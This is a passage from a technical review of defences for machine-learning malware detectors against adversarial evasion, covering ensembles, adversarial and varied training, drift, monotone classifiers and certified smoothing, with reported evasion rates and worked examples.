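An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks. Suppose two networks each give a malicious file a score of 3, and an alteration lowers the first score to −1 without affecting the second. The average is 1, so the ensemble still detects the file. But if both networks rely on the same fragile features, the alteration lowers both scores to −1 and averaging does not help. This fits Li and Li's finding that ensembles improve robustness when their members are already fairly robust, and that otherwise the effect of combining them is unpredictable.

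Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, combined an ensemble with min-max training. Their objective adds the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The network therefore trains on both the original and altered versions of every file, whereas SLEIPNIR replaces the original with the altered version. The inner search uses PGD with Adam, a common method that adapts the size of each step. The attacker may hide some features and add others. Each network also includes part of a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a file's original features from a noisy or altered copy. The classifier takes the autoencoder's internal representation as input, which should change little when an attacker alters the file.

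The team rechecked DREBIN's labels with VirusTotal before testing the framework on it. Of the 54,829 apps labeled benign that the team could obtain, 12,496 were flagged by at least one scanner and removed. Some of the false positives in earlier DREBIN results may therefore have been correct detections of unwanted software.

The table converts their accuracy figures for 800 malicious apps into evasion rates. All the attacks are white-box.

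| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With autoencoder | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with Adam (used in training) | 98.9% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| PGD, gradient signs | 100.0% | 9.6% | 14.5% | 26.4% |
| PGD, one feature per step | 100.0% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 11.5% |
| BGA | 100.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| BCA | 100.0% | 38.9% | 18.5% | 8.3% |
| Grosse | 100.0% | 39.3% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
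| Imitation of benign apps | 88.4% | 31.8% | 30.9% | 20.3% |

Adversarial training alone worked best against attacks that change many features, like the one used in training. It did much worse against BCA and the search of Grosse and colleagues, which change few features. The ensemble reduced those failures but was more vulnerable to the PGD attack that uses Adam and the one that follows gradient signs than a single network with an autoencoder was.

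Li and colleagues report that the ensemble averaged 89.14% accuracy against nine white-box attacks, an evasion rate of about 11%. The most successful attack evaded it 26.4% of the time.

The ensemble also raised more false alarms, with a false positive rate of 2.46% compared with 0.32% for the ordinary network. In a set of 10,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, the ordinary network would flag about 32 benign apps and the ensemble about 244. The ensemble would catch only one more malicious app, and the share of alarms that were correct would fall from about 75% to 29%.

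### Adding a network that detects alterations

Mixtures make it less likely that a search stalls at a low loss. *PAD* (2023) tries to prevent stalling by changing the problem the attacker faces. It adds a second network, called an adversary detector, which measures how far a feature vector departs from the usual distribution. The attacker must now mislead the malware detector while keeping the second network's score, g(x′), at or below some threshold τ. The inner search replaces this strict limit with a penalty and maximises

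L(θ, x′, y) − λ·g(x′)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The second network is built so that g is convex, meaning that it curves upward, and the penalty term −λ·g therefore curves downward. If the malware detector's loss is smooth enough, a large λ can outweigh any upward curve in the loss. For example, if L = x² and g = x², then λ = 2 turns the objective into −x², which has a single peak. The whole objective is then concave, so gradient steps cannot stop at a local peak below the maximum.

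The maximum of the penalised objective also gives an upper bound on the loss of any altered file that the second network accepts. Such a file has g(x′) ≤ τ, so its loss is at most that maximum plus λτ. If this sum is below 0.69, every accepted version is safe. PGD gives no such bound. However, a large λ can put the bound so far above the actual loss of any permitted version that it is no longer useful.

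*PAD* claims convergence guarantees and provable robustness for smooth models only. Ordinary ReLU networks don't meet that condition.

The practical version, PAD-SMA, also trains on a new mixed attack called Stepwise Mixture of Attacks. In the paper's experiments, PAD-SMA significantly outperformed the other defences, though its accuracy on unaltered files was slightly lower.

### Varied and narrow training examples

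Combining fixed searches is one way to cover more of S(x). In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) instead trained detectors on samples from attackers that learned by trial and error. In each of 15 rounds, a new attacker learned to evade the current detector. The researchers then added to the training set every altered sample that had evaded detection during this learning, from early attempts as well as later, more practised ones.

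They compared this with training on APG, a greedy attack that repeatedly picks the change that contributes most to evasion. APG always makes the same choices against the same detector, so it produces a narrower range of examples. Both attacks had full access to the detector and could only add features, using the same set of changes, so the comparison tests different ways of searching the same S(x).

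The data came from Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and two training years. They attacked only malware that all the detectors had caught before alteration. The evasion rates for the seven detectors were:

| Detector | Varied training, own attack | Varied training, other attack | Narrow training, own attack | Narrow training, other attack |
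|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 49.3% | 48.4% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 7.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 14.0% | 19.6% | 86.9% |
| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 46.6% | 25.7% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 12.2% | 86.4% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 16.3% | 35.6% | 62.4% |

On average, varied training protected the detectors better against both attacks. Narrow training can make a detector look safer than it is. The clearest example is the random forest, whose evasion rate was 7.8% under the attack used in training but 77.4% under the other.

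Two detectors were exceptions to the averages. APG still evaded HCC, a neural detector that learns by comparing pairs of apps, 51.2% of the time after varied training. DeepDrebin, the type of network that Grosse and colleagues introduced, gained little from the more varied examples. The higher of its evasion rates was 17.2% after varied training and 13.6% after narrow training, a difference within the study's margin of error. The strongest evidence for varied training therefore comes from detectors other than the plain networks used in most of the earlier experiments.

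McFadden and colleagues attribute the improvement to wider coverage of the possible attacks. Al-Dujaili and colleagues' blind-spot covering number is based on the same idea, which now has better experimental support. But the two kinds of training may also have used different numbers of examples, and the experiment does not separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

Varied training reduced accuracy on ordinary apps more than narrow training did. The mean F1 score in the first month of testing fell from 80.4 to 74.8 with varied training and to 77.3 with narrow training. Most of the loss from varied training came from three detectors: SecSVM fell from 78.7 to 60.8, DRMD from 76.8 to 65.9 and the linear SVM from 81.7 to 73.7. DeepDrebin's score was practically unchanged, so not every detector has to lose accuracy to gain this protection.

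### When the attacker gains new changes

Sometimes the designer does not know S(x) at all. In the AICS 2019 challenge, organised by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, entrants had to sort Windows malware into five types using feature vectors whose feature names had been replaced by numbers. The organisers had altered some of the test files, but did not reveal which ones, how they had altered them or which changes they had allowed.

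Li and colleagues entered an ensemble of ten networks. Because they did not know S(x), they trained on small changes to the features, which they call adversarial regularisation. Under the linear approximation behind FGSM, this penalises large gradients, which flattens the loss near each file. But an attacker who adds a feature changes its value from 0 to 1, which can move the file far outside the flat region. When the team tried this method on DREBIN, BCA still evaded the network 83.4% of the time, compared with 38.9% after training with the correct permitted changes.

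The ensemble won the challenge. Its F1 score, averaged across the five types, was 88.3% on unaltered files and 63.0% on altered ones. The harmonic mean of the two, 73.6%, determined the ranking. *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented an early version of the framework. It set out the six design principles before the organisers released the correct labels, so the team could not have chosen the principles to fit the test results.

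In a later run with five networks, the framework was 76.02% accurate on the altered contest files. It was 98.49% accurate on DREBIN, where the defender knew the permitted changes and the attacker had only partial knowledge of the detector. The team concludes from this contrast that knowing about the attack matters a great deal. That is plausible, but the two tests also used different features and operating systems, and telling five types of malware apart is harder than separating malware from benign apps. Those differences could explain much of the gap.

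McFadden and colleagues ran a more controlled test that isolated the effect of new changes. They trained the seven detectors using only half of the available changes, then gave the attacker the other half in steps. After varied training, the learned attacker evaded the detectors 8.7% of the time on average when limited to the changes used in training, and 91.3% of the time when it had the full set.

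Narrow training performed even worse, with the rate rising from 49.5% to 96.1%. The advantage of varied training shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5. Covering S(x) more thoroughly evidently does little to protect against versions outside it.

Min-max training lowers the maximum loss over S(x), the set of versions considered in training. If the attacker can now produce a larger set T(x) that contains S(x), the maximum loss over T(x) is at least as high as the maximum over S(x). Training places no upper limit on the maximum over T(x), which equals the maximum over S(x) only if none of the new versions has a higher loss than that.

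Robust training can even make an unlisted change more harmful. Suppose a detector gives a malicious file the score

s = 2 − 1.5a − 1.5b

where a and b are features that benign apps often have and the malware lacks. Adding either one lowers the score to 0.5, so the detector still flags the file. If S(x) allows the attacker to add a but not b, training may remove the weight on a and rely more on b:

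s = 2 − 3b

Adding *a* no longer has any effect, so the detector looks completely robust on S(x). But if an attacker finds a way to add *b*, the score falls to −1 and the detector passes a file that the original would have caught.

Real detectors use many features, so the shift may be less extreme. But Tsingenopoulos and colleagues observed a similar shift in one of their detectors. After it was trained against an attacker who could not replace API calls, those calls became its most important evidence. A designer who learns of a new permitted change therefore has to add it to S(x) and retrain the detector.

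### When the malware itself changes

Detectors also lose accuracy when nobody attacks them. Malware authors write new programs and benign software changes, so later files differ from the training files, which researchers call drift. In McFadden and colleagues' experiments, the detectors' mean F1 score was 80.4 in the first test month but averaged 26.7 over an evaluation of up to three years.

A weaker guarantee can still hold when the distribution of files changes. Suppose that 2% of files in the old distribution have a permitted version that the detector misclassifies. If the probability of any set of files rises by at most five percentage points, that share cannot exceed 7%. But nobody can measure in advance how much next month's malware will shift the distribution. If a third of that malware comes from new families, the detector could miss all of that third without contradicting its earlier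 guarantee.

A common response to drift is active learning, in which analysts label a small number of informative new files and the designer retrains the detector on them. McFadden and colleagues simulated this with the 400 apps each month that the detector was least certain about. The evasion rates below come from attackers that learned during the original training period and did not adapt afterwards.

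| Training | Average F1 | Evasion, full access | Evasion, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning made the hardened detectors much better at recognising new malware, but the evasion rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Ordinary retraining favours any feature that lowers the loss on the new files, including the fragile ones that adversarial training had made the detector stop using.

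The remedy, robust active learning, adds one round of attack to every monthly update. A new attacker learns to evade the current detector using that month's malware, and the samples that succeed are added to the training data along with the new files. This kept nearly all of the F1 improvement and held the evasion rate below 1%.

That last figure probably overestimates security, because the test attackers never learned about the updated detectors. In the earlier comparison, where the attackers learned against the hardened detectors, the mean evasion rate was 9.9% rather than 0.1%. An attacker who adapted every month would probably do better against robust active learning too. The updated detectors also made many mistakes on unaltered files, with an average F1 of 49.0, so some malware would evade them without being disguised.

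### Protecting a detector that already adapts

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026), by a different team from the contest winners, tests adversarial training on AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to handle drift. AdvDA converts each program into an image and trains on many older labelled files and a few recent ones. One part of the network extracts features, and another tries to tell from those features whether a file is old or recent. The first part is trained to make this difficult, so that what the detector learns from older malware also applies to recent malware.

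The malware dates from March to December 2024. The researchers updated the detector five times. Each time, they trained it on files from March to May and 500 files from a more recent month, then tested it on malware from the following month. Between 27% and 50% of the malware families in each month had not appeared in the month before.

The two attacks tested, PGD and MalGuise, work very differently. PGD could change every pixel of the image by up to 2 or 8 on a scale of 255, without checking whether a working program could produce that image. MalGuise alters the program itself while preserving its behaviour, and needs only the detector's scores.

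Five defence variants trained the original detector further on altered files, including recent ones in every case. Three used PGD and differed in how they treated older files: one left them unchanged, one altered them to raise the loss, and one altered them to shift the detector's output as far as possible. The other two used MalGuise, one on recent malware alone and the other on both recent and older malware. Each PGD variant was trained at both pixel limits, so there were eight defended detectors in addition to the original.

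With a limit of 2, PGD evaded the original detector every time. Training on altered recent files reduced this to 28.6%, and raising the loss on older files as well reduced it to 3.2%. Robustness learned on old malware thus did carry over to new malware when the attack stayed the same. The table shows what happened when it changed:

| Training | PGD, limit 8 | MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
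|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.0% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD, limit 2, recent and older files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD, limit 8, recent files | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| PGD, limit 8, recent and older files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, recent files | 100.0% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, recent and older files | 100.0% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

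The detector that had resisted PGD at a limit of 2 failed 75.9% of the time when the limit rose to 8. Training with the larger limit reduced the failure rate to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware. Training against one of the two attacks, PGD or MalGuise, did not protect against the other. PGD shifts the whole image slightly, while MalGuise changes a few parts of it, so the two perturbation sets overlap little.

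Altering older malware with MalGuise lowered the evasion rate by only two more points, while the share of unaltered malware caught fell from 70.0% to 31.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that these alterations are too specific to individual programs to help with newer ones. Another possible reason is that only successful attacks produced replacements for the older malware, which could have left the detector with few examples of it. The extra computing time, about 18 hours for each monthly update, seems a smaller problem than the lost detections.

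The evidence on MalGuise is weaker than the evidence on PGD. MalGuise fooled the original detector only 12.9% of the time on average, and its success rate varied widely between months, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points. The researchers also attacked only malware that all nine detectors had caught. Because one of the nine caught so little malware, the test sample was skewed towards files that were easy to recognise, and evasion rates may be higher on other malware.

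Li and colleagues propose running one detector trained against PGD alongside another trained against MalGuise, and flagging any file that either classifies as malicious. An attacker would then have to evade both. But the false alarms would add up, so if each detector flagged a different 1% of benign files, the pair would flag 2%. They have not yet tested this combination, and it would still not cover changes that were not included in either detector's training.

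## Can a detector be built with no blind spot of a stated kind?

Finding one altered file that evades the detector proves that a blind spot exists, but a search that finds no such file does not prove that the detector has none. Certified robustness requires a proof that no member of S(x) changes the detector's decision.

A detector can rarely be checked against every version of a file that an attacker could produce. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) calculate in *RS-Del* that an attacker who can edit 128 bytes of a file can produce more than 10³⁰⁸ versions of it. A proof therefore has to cover many versions at once.

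One approach is to calculate a lower bound on the malicious score across S(x). Suppose a detector gives a malicious file the score 3 − 2.5a − 2.5b + 6ab, where a and b are features that an attacker can add. The four possible versions of the file score 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 4, all above zero, so none evades detection. Adding the lowest value of each term gives a quick bound of 3 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 0 = −2. This bound is correct but too loose to certify the detector, so a failed proof doesn't show that a blind spot exists.

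*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) applies verifiable training to PDF malware detectors, with guarantees against evasion by inserting or deleting parts of a document's structure. It keeps the permitted changes small to avoid raising the false positive rate.

### Detectors whose score never falls

The simplest proof applies when attackers can only add features. A detector is monotone if adding a feature never lowers its malicious score. Every altered version of a malicious file then scores at least as high as the original, so attackers can't hide malware that the detector already catches. Because the loss on a malicious file falls as its score rises, the inner maximum is at the original file.

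For example, take the score

s = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1.5

with a file labelled malicious when s is positive. Malware at (1,0,0) scores 0.5 and has a loss of 0.47. Adding the third feature raises the score to 1, adding the second raises it to 1.5, and adding both raises it to 2. The highest loss in S(x) is therefore 0.47, below the 0.69 needed for an error.

For every monotone detector, the min-max objective equals the ordinary loss. The designer can therefore minimise the ordinary loss while keeping the detector monotone, without searching for adversarial examples, however many features there are. A ReLU network with a single output for the malicious score is monotone if none of its weights is negative. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, starts with such a network, then relaxes the restriction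 to improve accuracy. Relaxing it can invalidate the proof of monotonicity, because even one negative weight may let an added feature lower the score.

The proof also fails if the attacker can remove features. Without its first feature, the malware at (1,0,0) scores −1.5 and passes as benign. The proof doesn't cover malware that the detector misses from the start, such as a file at (0,1,0), which scores −0.5.

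A monotone detector cannot treat a feature's presence as evidence that a program is benign, which makes it less accurate on ordinary files. Reversing how a feature is recorded can preserve some of this evidence. For example, an attacker can easily strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but cannot easily obtain one. If the feature is 1 when the signature is missing and 0 when it is present, the attacker can only raise it.

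### The detection rate given up

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) used this coding for signatures and reviewed the other features of an earlier Windows detector in the same way. They kept features that an attacker could not easily change, or could easily change in only one direction, and dropped those that were easy to change in both. For instance, they kept imported functions and file operations but dropped network addresses and header metadata. This left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

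An attacker who hides a program's contents with one packer can easily switch to another. If each packer has its own feature, the switch turns one feature off and another on. Incer and colleagues therefore replaced these features with a single one that records whether the program uses any packer.

They trained monotone decision trees on these features and ordinary trees on all the original ones. The data were 5.7 million VirusTotal scans of 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware on average, compared with 74.6% for the ordinary one. The gap ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points across the five dates. It combines the effects of dropping features and restricting the trees to be monotone, which the comparison does not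 separate.

Incer and colleagues also tried flagging a file if either detector flagged it. In one test, a monotone detector that caught 56% of malware and an ordinary one that caught 69% together caught 73%, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. Used alone, the ordinary detector caught 74% with a false positive rate of 0.9%. The combination therefore caught nearly as much unaltered malware as the ordinary detector alone, and the guarantee covered 56% of all malware. The other 17% that the combination caught could still evade detection after alteration.

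This guarantee depends on judgements about what attackers can easily do. Incer and colleagues consider it "not trivial" to remove an imported function from malware, but don't claim it is impossible. They say they aim to make evasion harder. Microsoft, which credits them with the idea, likewise says an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade a monotone model.

Monotonicity does not prevent drift either. The monotone detector trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware in the scans immediately afterward, but only 44% in June 2014. Its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%.

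Records of a running program suit the method because later activity cannot erase what the program has already done. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes models in which each new line of an execution log can raise, but never lower, the estimated probability that the program is malicious. An attacker therefore cannot hide malware by adding harmless activity to the log, but might still find a way to avoid the suspicious activity.

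### Rewriting any robust detector in monotone form

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, extend the argument from features to programs. They call a detector robust if no sequence of permitted changes to a program can turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. They prove that a detector is robust if permitted changes never lower any feature and the classifier is monotone in those features.

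The first condition rules out some common features. Suppose 10 of a file's 100 text strings contain a suspicious word. Adding 100 harmless strings leaves the count of suspicious strings at 10 but lowers their proportion from 10% to 5%. A certified detector can therefore use the count but not the proportion.

Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that every robust detector can be split into a function g, which transforms the features, and a monotone classifier applied to the result. Their proof assumes that permitted changes never lower a robust detector's score, but their definition allows the score to drop as long as it doesn't fall below the detection threshold. Using the verdict instead of the score repairs the argument. If a robust detector outputs 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, no permitted change can turn a 1 into a 0. The detector itself can therefore serve as g, followed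 by a monotone classifier that repeats the verdict.

A search restricted to detectors of this form therefore still includes every robust detector. But the result doesn't help a designer find g, because the easiest choice of g is a robust detector the designer already has.

### Learning the transformation from attacks

Gimenez and colleagues propose ERDALT, a method that is meant to learn g from examples of attacks. Its first layer, L, computes weighted sums of the features, and a monotone network takes those sums as input. For each example, the designer subtracts the original program's features from the altered program's to get a difference vector δ. Training pushes every entry of L(δ) to be zero or more.

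Suppose an attacker can replace one API call with an equivalent one. The first call's count falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1, so δ = (−1, +1). A detector that relies on the first count alone is vulnerable to this change. The sum of the two counts stays the same, and L can learn to use it instead.

If an attacker makes several changes, with differences δ₁ to δₙ, the output of L changes by L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ). No entry of this sum is negative, so the monotone network's score cannot fall. Gimenez and colleagues use this to prove that ERDALT is robust if there are finitely many possible difference vectors and all of them are known during training.

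Neither condition is likely to hold fully in practice. A designer has only a sample of attacks, and the same change can affect programs differently. For example, adding 100 strings lowers the proportion of suspicious strings by an amount that depends on how many strings the file already had. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe the trained detector as empirically robust rather than certified.

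The researchers compared several detectors trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows programs. One feature set was EMBER, a widely used collection of 2,381 static features. The other had 40 features, which the researchers chose because their values are hard to lower without a program's source code. The defences that learned from attacks used 1,033 adversarial examples.

The test ran eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught. The table gives the share of these programs that the detector still caught after every attack. It also gives the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The AUC is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

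| Detector | Features | AUC | Withstood all attacks | Proof of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | EMBER | 96.2% | 81.0% | No |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% | No |
| Random forest | EMBER, selected automatically | 95.2% | 100% | No |
| Monotone trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% | Yes, if attackers lack the source code |
| Monotone network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% | Yes, if attackers lack the source code |
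| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% | No |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% | No |

The two detectors with a proof were the least accurate. The monotone network had an AUC of 69.0%, meaning it rated a benign file as more suspicious than a malicious one in nearly a third of pairs, which is too often for practical use.

A simpler empirical method did better than ERDALT. It kept only the EMBER features that never decreased in any of the adversarial examples. A random forest trained on these features withstood every attack and had an AUC of 95.2%. ERDALT had a resistance of 96.0% and an AUC of 93.0%. Adding adversarial training raised its resistance to 100% but lowered its AUC to 85.5%. The random forest with hand-chosen features did nearly as well as the simpler method. Its resistance was 98.5%, meaning that the attacks disguised only three of the 200 programs.

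A result of 100% in this test is much weaker than a proof. With only 200 programs, the true evasion rate for the same attacks could still be as high as about 1.5%. The attacks used only the detector's output and ran under a short time limit. The adversarial training examples also appear to come from the same attack software, so the test is little evidence of how the detector would handle new kinds of changes.

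The experiment shows that monotonicity helps only with suitable features. On the full EMBER set, which contains many features that an attacker can lower, a monotone network withstood the attacks on 71.5% of programs, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. Adding ERDALT's first layer to the monotone network raised the figure to 96.0%.

### Voting over copies with missing bytes

A monotone detector can withstand any number of changes, but only of certain kinds. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote, withstands any kind of change up to a limited size.

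RS-Del applies smoothing to detectors that read raw bytes. Huang and colleagues make 1,000 copies of a file, deleting each byte independently with probability p and joining what remains. MalConv, trained on files shortened in the same way, classifies each copy, and the file gets the majority label.

Suppose p is 99.5% and an attacker replaces r bytes. The replacements affect a copy only if at least one of them survives deletion. All of them disappear with probability pʳ, and the copy is then the same as one made from the original file. If a share μ of the original's copies receive the malicious label, the share after the attack is at least

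μ − (1 − pʳ)

The label cannot change while this is above ½. With μ = 0.9, the detector can withstand up to 101 replaced bytes, and even with a unanimous vote the certified limit is only 138. Huang and colleagues prove that inserting or deleting a byte does no more harm than replacing one, so the certificate covers any mixture of the three.

The proof is exact, but the detector can only estimate μ from a sample of copies. Huang and colleagues used 4,000 further copies per file and a 95% confidence level, so a small share of the certificates could be wrong.

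The RS-Del experiments used Sleipnir2, which combines malware from the 2018 SLEIPNIR experiment with new benign files, and VTFeed, a larger collection from VirusTotal. The certified edit in the table is the median over the test files.

| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Certified edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
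| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

Deleting more bytes makes the certificate larger but leaves less of each copy to classify. On Sleipnir2, certifying 137 bytes lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. On VTFeed, certifying half as many bytes lowered it by 12 points, so the small loss on Sleipnir2 may not hold for other collections.

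Robustness to edits matters more for malware than for benign files, so Huang and colleagues also tried flagging a file when as few as 5% of the votes were malicious. They made MalConv stricter about voting malicious to keep the false positive rate at 0.5%. The median certified edit rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malware and fell to 10 bytes for benign files, while the share of malware missed barely changed.

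### Edits too large to certify

A certificate of 137 bytes covers about 0.06% of a typical file in Sleipnir2. Small edits can still matter, since Huang and colleagues found that 83% of matches in a set of handwritten detection rules were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. But most successful attacks on neural detectors change far more bytes.

The table compares attacks on an ordinary MalConv detector and on RS-Del with 97% deletion. At that deletion rate, no certificate can exceed 22 bytes. The displacement and unused-space attacks are white-box.

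| Attack | Median edit | Sleipnir2, ordinary | Sleipnir2, RS-Del | VTFeed, ordinary | VTFeed, RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Unused header bytes | 58 bytes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Displacement | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Unused space in the file | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| Adding benign sections | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100.0% |

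Attacks small enough to certify against rarely fooled even the ordinary detector. These results suggest that the certificate has little practical benefit against known attacks on MalConv, though it also covers small edits that nobody has tried. Against larger attacks, smoothing reduced the evasion rate in four cases and raised it in two. Huang and colleagues describe certification against edits of thousands or millions of bytes as an open challenge.

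The smoothed detector also took about nine to ten seconds to classify a 1 MB file. Most of that time was spent creating the copies, although Huang and colleagues had not optimised that step.

DRSM (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes a vote over pieces of the file instead of random copies. MalConv classifies each piece separately. If it labels 15 of 20 pieces malicious, an attacker who controls four of those 15 can reduce the vote to 11 against 9, which is still a malicious majority. Controlling five would produce a tie. The detector can classify every piece, so this certificate involves no sampling error.

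The guarantee is useful when an attacker changes one continuous stretch of bytes, because that affects few pieces. Changes scattered through the file can affect all of them. Huang and colleagues object that research on malware evasion seldom assumes a single stretch, and that many published attacks can break the defence. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a similar vote and claims certificates for inserted and appended bytes as well as overwritten ones. These certificates also hold only while the attacker influences few enough pieces.

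### Later smoothing methods

RS-Del uses one deletion rate for every file, although a short file can lose almost all its information at a rate that suits a long one. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the rate to properties of the input, such as its length. On language tasks, this increased the median number of certified versions by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The number of permitted edits grows much less. For a file of bytes, each additional edit multiplies the number of versions by at least about 255, so a factor of 10³⁰ would correspond to at most 12 or so extra edits.

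*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to EMBER features. The method makes 50 copies of a file's features, removes some groups of features from each copy, and alters about a tenth of the remaining features with random noise. A vote over the copies gives the label. The paper computes the certified distance with a formula for smoothing that adds Gaussian noise to every feature.

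That formula does not hold when most features receive no noise. Suppose a classifier labels a file malicious when one feature exceeds 0.5, and a malicious file has a value of 0.51 for that feature. If a fifth of the feature groups are missing from each copy and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, about 76% of the copies are labeled malicious. With enough copies, the formula would certify the verdict against any change of up to about 0.2. But lowering the feature by 0.02 reduces that share to about 4% and changes the verdict.

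The experiments don't make up for the missing proof. Giri and colleagues altered malware with a tool that rewrites a program's code while preserving its behaviour, but the unprotected classifier caught 99.80% of it, compared with 99.86% for the smoothed one. A large difference appeared only after they added random noise to the features, a much weaker test than a deliberate attack.
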